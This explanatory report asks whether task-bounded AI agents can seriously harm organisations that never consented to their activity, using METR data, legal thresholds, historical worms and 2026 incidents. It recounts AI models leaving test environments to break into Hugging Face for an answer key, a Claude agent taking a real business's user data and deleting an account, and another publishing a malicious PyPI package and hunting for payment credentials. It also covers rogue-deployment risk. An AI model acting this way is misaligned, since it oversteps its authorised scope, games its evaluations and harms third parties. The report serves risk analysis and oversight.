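# Whether a short-horizon, narrowly scoped AI agent can seriously damage organisations that never agreed to its activity

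## What the question means and what counts as serious damage

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during a security test, two of its AI models had left the environment meant to contain them. They had then broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get information that would help them pass. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. The public accounts describe a search for the test's answer key and no plan beyond the test. The case raises the question of whether an AI agent that handles the next steps of a job well, but has no long-term plan and no goal beyond the job, can still seriously harm an organisation that never agreed to its activity.

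Several words in that question have more than one meaning, so the definitions come first.

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model reads its task, chooses an action such as running a command or opening a web page, reads the result, and chooses the next action. It can take hundreds of actions without a person approving each one.

A third party is a person or organisation that neither runs the agent nor agreed to bear its effects. If a company's agent wipes the company's own database, the company is not a third party, though customers who lose their records usually are. A third party need not be connected to the people running the agent. The lawyer Bloch, in *AI models broke out and attacked a third party*, argues that every organisation is exposed, especially one holding information or access that would help an agent reach its objective.

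A credential is a password, key or token that gives access to a system. A capture-the-flag exercise is a security test in which the agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Suppose an agent in such an exercise finds a credential for an unrelated company's server and logs in. This is an out-of-scope action, one that affects a system or person the task was not meant to involve. If the agent logged in to copy the answer and skip the exercise, it was also reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the scorer's designers did not intend. A supply-chain attack harms victims through software or services they already trust. The usual example is a malicious package in a public code library, because other people's programs may download it automatically.

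### Three meanings of "short horizon"

People who call an agent "short-horizon" may mean that its aims don't reach far ahead, that it runs only briefly, or that it can reliably finish only short tasks. These properties can vary separately. For example, a taxi driver's aim ends when the passenger gets out, even if the journey takes all night, and you can't infer from either fact how difficult a route the driver could manage.

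In this report, an agent has a short horizon if its aims end with its current task, however many hours the run lasts. "Aims" means the outcomes its actions steer towards, whether or not it has inner wants. An agent has a narrow scope if its operator gave it one bounded task and it pursues nothing else.

"Short-horizon" here describes an agent's aims rather than the length of its run, because some of the runs that reached outsiders were long. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, OpenAI's models were in Hugging Face's live systems for about four and a half days, and their stated objective throughout was to get the answer key to a benchmark. That run still counts as short-horizon because nothing in the public account served a purpose that would outlast the test. A short-horizon agent can therefore have far more time to act than the few minutes the term might suggest.

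Task length is the meaning with numbers behind it, and most of them come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, by the time a human expert needs for it, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability. METR runs an agent on a large set of software tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. Written out, the curve is

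P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human expert's time, h is the agent's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the "50% horizon". That is a generous reading of "reliably", and METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter. Nor does a given horizon mean even odds on every task of that length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

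METR's newest measurements appeared on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

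The one-week figure is uncertain, because most of the human times in the new task set are estimates, and METR had warned that its previous set could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is a much easier jump than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

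The figure also depends heavily on the kind of work. Faisal reports that the writer and investor Ramez Naam calculated the horizon for real-world tasks at 80% reliability, using internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. Naam's estimate was about nine minutes for Google and an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI. Estimates of a week and nine minutes can both be fair, since they refer to different tasks and success rates.

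None of these numbers measures how far ahead an agent's aims extend. METR states that its horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can act on its own, and agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. So an agent could have a week-long METR horizon, finish its run in an afternoon and have no aim that extends beyond the run. Such an agent would be very capable and still short-horizon in the sense that matters here.

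An agent's aims are harder to determine than its running time, and some cases will be borderline. Bloch recounts one that Alibaba's researchers reported in March 2026. During training, an experimental agent called ROME diverted some of its own computing power to mine cryptocurrency, which nobody had asked it to do. Bloch's explanation is that more computing power was useful for the task. If so, the agent's aim still ended with the task. But mining cryptocurrency is an odd way to finish a task, and someone else could interpret the same behaviour as pursuit of an unrelated goal. Calling an agent "short-horizon" in such a case is a judgement about a pattern of behaviour that can be wrong.

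### Tactical and strategic competence

Tactical competence is skill at carrying out the next steps, such as finding a weakness, writing code or using a password. Strategic competence is skill at choosing worthwhile aims, weighing consequences, making long-term plans and keeping gains over time.

A short-horizon, narrowly scoped AI agent is like a removal crew. A good crew can get a piano down a narrow staircase and load a van so that nothing shifts, yet it can be hopeless at strategic questions, such as whether the family should move or can afford the new house. If it went to the wrong address, the same skills would let it empty a stranger's house.

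Current models do seem lopsided in this way. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Training methods partly explain this. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, works well where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to show.

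This is only indirect evidence about strategy. Designing an evaluation is very different from planning a campaign against a company and keeping its gains, and METR had few tasks of this kind. The gap may also be closing. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Still, strong tactical and weak strategic competence fairly describes many of the agents people run now.

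### What consent changes

Companies often pay people to break into their systems. Before a hired tester starts, the two sides normally agree in writing which machines the tester may attack, which methods are off limits and when the work will happen. The company checks its backups and tells the staff who need to know, and the two sides exchange phone numbers. If a server crashes during the test, someone calls the tester, the tester stops, and the engineers know what to undo.

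A third party has done none of this. Its backups may be old. Its staff can't tell a clumsy test from a criminal attack, so they have to assume the worst, and they don't know who to call. According to Lowenstein Sandler's timeline, Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems itself and disclosed it on 16 July 2026. OpenAI attributed it to its own models on 21 July, so for five days no attacker had been publicly named. Sometimes the third party doesn't notice the intrusion. Anthropic says the three organisations that its models broke into during tests had not detected the activity before the company told them.

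An intrusion that takes nothing and breaks nothing still harms an organisation that did not invite it, because the organisation must pay for an investigation to learn that the intruder was harmless. This is true whatever the intruder intended, and even if the intrusion also helps the victim by exposing a weak password. Some companies do publish standing invitations to outside testers, with limits, and an agent that stayed inside those limits would have a kind of consent.

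Consent also lets the parties settle in advance who pays, through a contract that can cap liability, require insurance and assign losses to each side. Lowenstein Sandler describes the 2026 cases as action against "a third party outside the contractual chain", where none of those terms exist and the evidence is held by parties whose interests differ. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn't disappear*, written by an adviser at the security company KnowBe4, identifies the critical moment as when an agent starts interacting with the systems of someone who has not consented, after which the law on unauthorised access may apply. An AI model has no legally recognised state of mind, so the adviser expects the questions about intent and care to focus on the organisation that deployed it.

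### Four levels of damage

"Damage" can mean anything from a wasted morning to a disaster. The levels below grade it by what happened to the third party. The examples for the first three levels use an online shop.

| Level | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Staff time | Two engineers spend a day reading logs and changing passwords |
| Moderate | Intrusion or data loss that the victim contains within days | An agent copies customer records, and the shop shuts it out the same week |
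| Serious | Operations halt, or the victim loses a major amount of data or money | The shop can't take orders for two weeks, or loses its order history for good |
| Catastrophic | Harm that passes the thresholds set in law | More than $1 billion in property damage, or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured |

Whether harm is "major" depends on the victim. Losing $200,000 would barely affect a large bank but might close a small charity. An agent has seriously harmed an organisation only if the harm reaches the third level. A moderate intrusion does real harm and may be a crime, but it falls short of that level.

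The grade depends only on the damage done, however alarming the method was. A near miss is a harmful attempt that failed or that someone stopped before it did damage. It therefore gets no level, but it can still be good evidence of what agents could do.

Legal thresholds help to fix the ends of the scale, and the bottom one is low. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (U.S. Code, *18 U.S.C. § 1030*, 2018) is the main US law against hacking. Under it, someone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage faces up to five years in prison for a first offence if the loss to one or more people within a year comes to "at least $5,000". Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to the offence and restoring systems, so fifty hours of staff time at $100 an hour would be enough. An incident can pass this threshold and still be minor on the scale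 above. Other harms, including physical injury and interference with a patient's medical care, can take the place of the $5,000 loss, so an intrusion at a hospital can qualify however small the financial loss.

The threshold measures only the size of the damage, so meeting it doesn't establish that anyone is guilty of an offence. The damage offences in the U.S. Code all require someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally, which is hard to apply when a program chose the action and its operator expected something else.

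Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by the kind of harm it causes and sets no minimum financial loss. An incident or malfunction of an AI system qualifies if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in counts only if it leads to one of these harms.

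The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code for the companies that build such models, comes closer to the cases at issue. According to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers who sign must report within two days if their model has led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. It is less clear how bad a breach must be to count as "serious". Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves unanswered. The infrastructure wording fits the serious level well, but the breach wording could also cover many moderate cases.

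The highest threshold on the scale comes from California's Senate Bill 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as the date it took effect. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. That dollar figure is 200,000 times the American hacking threshold.

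Under the California law, the harm must be large enough and must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* includes among them a cyberattack without meaningful human intervention and evading the control of the developer or user. Agents can run in many copies at once, so they could carry out a thousand separate break-ins costing $2 million each. The total would be $2 billion, but it might still not meet the definition because the harm came from separate incidents. The definition does not require the model to have a long-term plan, so an agent whose aims ended with its task could meet it if one cyberattack along the way did enough damage.

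## Why a short planning horizon need not limit the damage

A legal definition that allows for short-horizon agents doesn't show that such an agent could do that much harm. The argument that it could do so without a long-term plan rests on four points. Many harmful acts take only a moment. An agent's task usually puts no value on what outsiders lose. A failure that is rare in one run becomes likely across a million runs. And because organisations share software, one bad act can reach many of them.

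### Harmful acts that take a moment

A single command can delete a database, publish a private file, or post a credential where strangers will copy it. These acts take so little planning that people can do them by accident, for example by emailing a salary spreadsheet to the whole company. Undoing the damage may take weeks, and nobody can make a published secret private again.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to price the risk of what agents do, calls an action "side-effect-bearing" if it meets two conditions. The action must change something outside the agent, such as a financial ledger or a production system, compared with what would have happened had the agent done nothing. The agent must also be unable to reverse the change by itself within agreed limits of time and cost. The definition doesn't depend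 on how long the action took or what it was for, so a payment that takes half a second can count.

Agents already have tools for sending emails, executing code and modifying databases. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which draws on evidence from 177,000 agent tools, attributes past accidents to agents with these abilities.

Someone already logged in with the right permissions can delete a hospital's records in a second, but getting that access may take hundreds of steps. Tactical competence covers those steps, and an agent can take them without any idea of what it would do after the task is over.

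### What the task leaves out

An agent that can do harm needs only a small reason to do it. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because that is the quickest way across.

They named this the problem of "negative side effects". To put it in symbols, let R(a) be the task reward from a course of action a, and let L(a) be the loss that a causes to everyone else, in the same units. The designer would like the agent to choose the action that maximises

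R(a) − L(a)

but has told it to maximise R(a). Suppose one method succeeds 90% of the time and harms nobody, while another succeeds 91% of the time and costs a stranger $1 million. An agent that looks only at R will pick the method that costs the stranger $1 million. As Amodei and colleagues put it, such an agent might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" in its task.

Economists call L an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. A factory that pays for its coal but not for the laundry its soot dirties will burn too much coal. Amodei and colleagues described avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, since there is no need to prevent a side effect that everybody likes.

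The comparison also shows why the horizon's length matters less than one might expect. A longer horizon adds later rewards to R, but it doesn't add L. A factory owner with a thirty-year plan can pollute as much as one who plans a week ahead. A short horizon can even remove a restraint, because an agent that had to deal with the same people next year would have some reason not to wreck their systems. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, AIs motivated mainly by performing well in training and tests are often "too myopic to care about being caught".

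The usual remedy for an externality is to make whoever causes the cost pay for it, through a tax or a lawsuit. That works only if the victim can identify who is responsible. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a badly configured price-monitoring agent sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for everyone else. The company can see the traffic but can't tell whose account is behind it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found effects on third parties clearly visible in 30 of the artefacts it examined. The person who needed a remedy was often not the one who had given the agent permission, and the affected third parties rarely got notice of the action or a way to challenge it.

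Amodei and colleagues considered several ways to add L to the objective and found problems with each. A designer can penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but can't list everything in the world that might break. A penalty for any change to the surroundings would make the robot resist changes that other people make. The penalty could instead apply to differences from what would happen if the robot did nothing, but doing nothing is dangerous when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box.

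Another possible safeguard is to limit the agent's influence, but one standard measure of influence can miss the damage a brief act could do. It measures how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. A button that cuts the power to a million homes therefore counts as a single bit of influence, because the agent can only press it or not press it. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a full solution would require the agent to understand the value of everything around it, including things its reward ignores.

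The side-effects argument needs some care when applied to language models instead of box-pushing robots. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is mostly about agents that learn from a reward. Today's models have also learned from a vast amount of human writing, and developers train them to avoid harm, so an outsider's losses can affect what a model does even when the task doesn't mention them. A model asked to tidy one folder will normally leave other people's folders alone. The argument therefore shows that the task itself doesn't protect outsiders, but it doesn't prove that agents will harm them. Any protection has to come from the rest of the model's training and from whatever limits the operator sets.

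That training doesn't always work on difficult tasks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to have completed them.

Sometimes an agent misjudges what its action will do. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that destroyed its own mail server to protect a secret for someone other than its owner. It had failed to realise that its owner would lose the use of the server too. It could have asked the person to change their password instead. The harm fell on the owner, not a third party, but the case shows that poor judgement, which people often cite as a reason not to worry about these agents, can make the damage worse.

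Explanations differ as to why agents choose such routes. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Newport blames unpredictability. A language model produces plausible next steps, which can include steps that no sensible engineer would take. Newport compares running such an agent unsupervised to strapping a weed trimmer to a dog and hoping that it tidies the garden. The dog can jump the fence and damage the neighbours' cars without having a plan.

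Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured something close to this unpredictability. They gave models the same questions at least 30 times each and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from run to run, as when it keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes. In science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Hägele and colleagues expect AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

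Their leading models date from 2025, and their tests measured wrong answers and failed code rather than harm to anyone. METR's word "routinely" also suggests that the cheating isn't purely random, because an agent that often cheats when a task is hard has a consistent tendency. The most likely source of that tendency is training that rewarded the agent for high scores. But neither randomness nor such a tendency involves a long-term plan. Both sides could agree with Scientific American, which wrote of recent incidents that agents "need no independent agenda to cause damage".

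### Many copies and shared software

Whether failures are random or consistent does affect how they add up. If they are random, each run is another ticket in a lottery. When the chance of failure in one run is p, the chance of at least one failure in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p, the chance of failure on each run, is 1 in 100,000, a company that tests its agent a thousand times has only about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. If customers then run the agent a million times, they should expect about ten failures, and the chance of no failures is about 1 in 22,000. A company can therefore test in good faith and still release an agent that is almost certain to fail somewhere.

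If a model's failures are consistent, copying it causes a different problem. When one employee cuts corners, a colleague may be more careful. But ten thousand copies of a model share the same tendencies, so a situation that causes one to fail may cause many to fail at about the same time.

A fast agent leaves people less time to step in. It can take a hundred actions while the person responsible for it is at lunch. The legal scholar Kolt (2026) argues that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as monitoring and enforcement, might not work for AI agents operating at "unprecedented speed and scale".

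A single act can harm many organisations if they depend on the same software or service. In a supply-chain attack through a public code library, the agent needs to upload the malicious package only once, and it doesn't need to know who the victims are. If a company stores files or runs payments for thousands of others, one deletion there can halt work at all of them.

### A rough model of the loss

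These points fit into a simple formula:

expected loss = runs × chance of an out-of-scope act × chance that the act reaches a real system × loss per case

The chance of reaching a real system applies only to runs in which the agent has already acted outside its scope, and the loss per case is the average loss from the acts that reached a real system.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose people run an agent 1,000,000 times, and 1 run in 100,000 includes an out-of-scope act. If half of those ten acts reach a real system, and each of these five harmful cases costs $200,000, the expected loss is $1 million. That averages only $1 per run, a small amount for a useful product, but five outsiders may bear the whole loss while the operator collects the benefit from all million runs.

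Now suppose that one harmful case in 1,000 costs $1 billion instead of $200,000. Five harmful cases per million runs would then include an average of 0.005 billion-dollar cases, which add about $5 million to the total and account for roughly five-sixths of it.

| Share of harmful cases that cost $1 billion (invented) | Added expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $50,000 | $1.05 million |
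| 1 in 5,000 | $1 million | $2 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5 million | $6 million |

At odds of 1 in 1,000, about 199 out of every 200 batches of a million runs would contain no billion-dollar case. Anyone estimating the risk from a typical batch would see five modest incidents, conclude that the expected loss was $1 million, and underestimate it by a factor of six. A record of small incidents is therefore weak evidence that large ones won't happen.

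The same feature makes the model easy to abuse. Anyone can produce an alarming total by inventing a large enough disaster and a probability that nobody can check. The total depends almost entirely on the share of cases that turn out to be enormous, and we couldn't work out that share even from a well-measured rate of ordinary incidents.

The formula also treats the number of runs as fixed. In practice, an operator who learned of the first harmful case might stop the agent and prevent the rest. That would cut the loss only if the first case was easy to notice and wasn't itself the billion-dollar one.

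### Two programs that could not plan

Two older programs help to test whether software with no strategic ability can cause a billion-dollar loss. Neither contained an AI model or could plan anything.

The Morris worm appeared on the evening of 2 November 1988. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help, and this one spread through weak passwords and flaws in common software. According to GAO (1989), the auditing office of the US Congress, by early the next morning it had reached thousands of the slightly more than 60,000 computers then on the internet. It clogged machines at NASA's Ames Research Center, MIT and many other research sites. Robert Morris, who wrote it, hadn't expected it to copy itself so fast.

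Nobody knows exactly how many computers the worm infected. The famous figure of 6,000 came from taking an estimate that 10% of MIT's machines were infected and applying it to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly estimated that the worm infected between 1,000 and 3,000 computers and cost between $100,000 and $10 million. Ames estimated its loss at $72,500, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated $100,000, mostly in staff time.

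The worm destroyed no files, and most sites had removed it within two days. On the four-level scale, it was a minor or moderate incident for each victim, even though it disrupted most of the major research centres in the United States. Experts told GAO that a slightly different version could have erased files, or stayed hidden for weeks while changing them. That version would have done far more harm without any planning by the worm.

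In June 2017, NotPetya entered companies through accounting software that firms in Ukraine used for tax reporting. It then spread by itself through their networks and destroyed data by scrambling it. It reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. The White House later blamed the Russian military and called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate".

*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) lists the costs that eight large companies reported, which total about $1.8 billion. The drug maker Merck lost about $670 million and couldn't fill orders for some vaccines. FedEx lost $400 million, and customers of its European delivery business still faced delays six weeks after the attack. The shipping company Maersk lost about $300 million and had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs over ten days. The advertising group WPP lost only about $15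 million, partly because its systems weren't fully connected.

Crosignani and colleagues compared the profits of firms that bought from the eight companies with those of similar firms that didn't. They estimated that the customers lost $7.3 billion, four times as much as the companies that NotPetya hit directly. The losses were concentrated among customers with few alternative suppliers. Many of these customers may never have had NotPetya on their computers.

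Estimates of the overall cost vary widely. The Council on Foreign Relations cited an early count of $1.2 billion, which covered only companies that had reported losses, and said the real cost was probably much higher. The US Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) put the losses of three victims alone at nearly $1 billion. CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* gives a worldwide figure of up to $10 billion.

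Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports an estimate by the security firm ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. If that share refers to money, and most of the eight companies' $1.8 billion in damage was outside Ukraine, the total must be around $9 billion or more, which is close to CyberScoop's upper figure. But the calculation doesn't work if ESET was counting infected machines, which it may have been.

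Both programs copied themselves, so the number of victims grew without anyone doing more work. But an AI agent looking for the answer to a test has no particular reason to copy itself, and one that breaks into a single server has one direct victim. To reach thousands, it would have to go through shared software or a service that many organisations depend on.

People also built NotPetya to destroy. Russian officers chose the target country and an entry point that most companies operating there had installed. Their strategy was good, and the program only carried it out. The Morris worm is a better match for an agent that goes astray, because its author didn't intend the disruption, and it cost at most $10 million. The attack cost much more than the accident, as someone who thinks strategy matters would predict.

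Yet much of NotPetya's damage was unplanned, as far as the public record shows. It was an attack on Ukraine that, according to Crosignani and colleagues, "inadvertently spread beyond its original target". It stopped Merck's vaccine production without anyone needing to select that as a target. Unplanned damage can therefore reach billions of dollars, although in this case it followed from a deliberate attack.

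### What an agent loses without strategy

The case against worrying is that serious damage usually takes more than a series of clever steps. An attacker also has to pick valuable targets, stay hidden, keep its access and profit from what it finds. On this view, an agent without strategic competence can't do these things, so it is more a nuisance than a serious threat.

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, covering February to March 2026, supports much of this. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and private information about how the companies used them. It asked whether agents could set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

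METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal unauthorised operation, but that they couldn't hide a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or sustain it if the company made stopping it a high priority. Agents did well on work that is easy to check, including finding security weaknesses. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting an opponent's actions. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

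Redwood Research gives further reasons to think that AIs with short-term aims are safer than AIs with long-term ones. Their aims often take few resources to satisfy. Their copies don't share a goal, so one copy might report another for a reward. They can't wait for a better opportunity, so people tend to notice their misbehaviour early. It is also hard to take over anything large in a few actions.

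METR's findings are limited evidence about the risk to outside organisations. They describe models from early 2026, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months". They also concern a company looking for agents on its own computers, where it can read the logs and cut the power. A third party can disconnect its own servers, but it can't switch off an agent that runs on someone else's. Most importantly, METR studied whether agents could keep control of something, but an agent can do a victim serious harm without keeping control of anything.

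A possible reply to the objection, then, is that weak strategy reduces the agent's gains more than it reduces the victim's losses. How well this reply works depends on which ability the agent lacks.

The argument that a short planning horizon limits an agent works best for profit, but a victim's losses are no smaller when the attacker fails to make money. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, yet victims who paid couldn't recover their files, because its makers hadn't designed it to keep track of the codes that would unlock them. It was worthless as a money-making scheme, and Merck still lost $670 million. The attackers did gain something, because they wanted destruction.

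Only some harms require an intruder to keep access. Someone who wants to read a company's email for a year has to stay in the network that long, but someone who wants to delete it needs to get in only once. If the Morris worm had erased files on Wednesday night, removing the worm by Friday wouldn't have restored them.

An agent's lack of stealth is a bigger problem for the reply. Early detection often keeps a moderate incident from becoming serious, and a clumsy agent gives its victim more chances to notice it and its operator more reason to stop the other copies. This protects the victim against slow harms, such as weeks of quiet copying or tampering, but the victim may not notice a sudden deletion or leak until the damage is done.

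The reply is weakest on choosing targets. Most computers that an agent might happen to access are not worth $1 billion to anyone. A human strategist looks for the one piece of software that a whole country has to install, whereas an agent without that aim would reach it only by luck. In the invented example, this could cut the odds from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, and the added loss from $5 million to $50,000. Anyone who thinks that agents reach their targets at random should accept the lower figure and most of the objection.

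But an agent's task leads it towards organisations that hold something useful for that task, as Bloch pointed out, so its movements aren't random. Usefulness to a task is a crude but informative guide to value. A popular code library or file host is useful for many tasks, for much the same reason that many organisations would be in trouble if it failed.

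## Four intrusions by Claude models during security tests

In July 2026 an AI agent trying to win a capture-the-flag exercise uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. The agent ran on Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. In four known cases in 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during such exercises. These cases are a fairly good test of the theoretical argument, because each agent had one bounded task and no plan beyond it, and the organisations it hit had not agreed to its activity.

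Anthropic found the cases by searching its own records. It began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, and had found three by the next day. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. In August, staff collecting records for METR found a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic added in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) on 9 September.

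### What the tests had in common

Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability before release to learn what safeguards they need. Irregular, an outside testing firm, built the exercises in all four cases. The prompt set the task in a fictional scenario and told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access.

The statement about the internet was false. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and a configuration mistake had left a live connection open. Neither company noticed until the July search.

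The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag, whereas a hired tester has a list of permitted machines. Without anyone knowing it, these agents could reach the whole internet.

In each of the seven runs, one agent worked alone for between about 10 and 34 hours. Four runs used Claude Opus 4.7, and the other three used an unreleased research model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Mythos 5. The models had gone through safety training, but Anthropic had left off the filters that stop customers from using Claude for hacking. That is normal in such tests, because they are meant to measure what a model can do without the filters.

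### Opus 4.7 attacks a company with the wrong name

Opus 4.7's task was to break into a made-up company's chat application and find the name of one user. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the agent spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target without making progress. It then searched for anything else the company might own and found a real business with a nearly identical name and a live web application.

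The agent was looking for a single name. Within about 100 actions of finding the business, it had downloaded every user's email address, read other user data, found credentials and deleted a user's account. It also copied the chat histories of users, who were third parties too.

Anthropic's two accounts of the losses differ. In July it reported that the agent had taken credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It called this the most serious impact it had found and mentioned no deletion. In September it added the bulk download, and the agent's own count of 433 users fits the several hundred rows reported in July. The extent of the deletion is less clear, because one summary refers to deleted records but the detailed timeline shows only one deleted account. When researchers questioned the model afterwards, it said its command had likely deleted a real user's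 record. The documented permanent loss is therefore probably one account, though Anthropic doesn't say whether the business could restore it.

The agent worked out in its written reasoning that the business was real, but then assumed that the business must be part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the right name. The attack ended when the application's server stopped responding. Anthropic does not explain why the server failed.

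Agents in three other runs of the exercise made the same mistake and attacked the same business. The agent found accounts in the business's system that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left. Because copies of a model share its tendencies, a single coincidence of names led to four break-ins at the company.

### Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package

Mythos 5 had to attack a different fictional company. A document in the simulation indicated that someone at the company regularly installed a certain Python package, but nobody had registered a package of that name on PyPI, the real, public registry for Python packages. The agent decided to attempt a supply-chain attack by publishing a malicious package there under that name and waiting for the company to install it.

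The agent took more than 1,300 actions between deciding to publish and publishing. It needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, and the email providers it tried required a phone number. Phone numbers cost money, so the agent tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. None of this worked, and it eventually found an email provider that didn't ask for a phone number.

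An agent with a very small aim can still seek money and a false identity if it needs them to achieve that aim. The record of this run shows that the agent wanted money to get the flag, and that every step served that goal. Someone who saw only the middle of the run might have concluded that the agent wanted to get rich. By contrast, it was unclear whether the Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency during training wanted to get rich.

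Once the package was online, 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security vendors, which routinely install new packages on isolated machines to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its own credentials in the process, and the agent used them to get into that vendor's live database. The agent had no information about that vendor when it uploaded the package. It was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

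In *Edition 14*, the journalist Hakan (2026) checked parts of this account against PyPI's public records. They show that the package was uploaded on 18 July and that PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes. Anthropic had first said that it was available for about an hour, then about 90 minutes, and finally less than an hour. Hakan also found 19 downloads through Python's standard installer, which is compatible with Anthropic's count of 15 systems because one system can download a package more than once.

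Anthropic credits PyPI's automatic security systems with the package's quick removal, while Heute's *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026), a report in an Austrian tabloid, credits a security expert in Vienna who spotted the package and warned people about it. Both may have played a part.

The package looked like a criminal's work to the people who had to deal with it. OSV's *MAL 2026 10779* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious software, places it in a category for campaigns with "clearly malicious intent, like infostealers", although it also attributes the package to Anthropic's agent in a badly configured test. The disclosure also created work for a company that the agent had not accessed. On 31 July, Sharma (2026) assured readers in *Anthropic Incident* that the security firm StepSecurity was not the unnamed victim and that Anthropic had confirmed this in writing.

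The package's name resembled that of mlflow, a tool that people downloaded about 778,000 times that day. Hakan suggests that if 1% of those downloads had gone to the malicious package instead, it could have stolen around 7,800 sets of credentials on the first day.

That figure is probably much too high for this case. The 1% is a guess, and the figure is based on the package staying online all day. If downloads were spread evenly, 1% of those made over 18 minutes would be about 97. Many downloads also come from automated systems that fetch the same package repeatedly.

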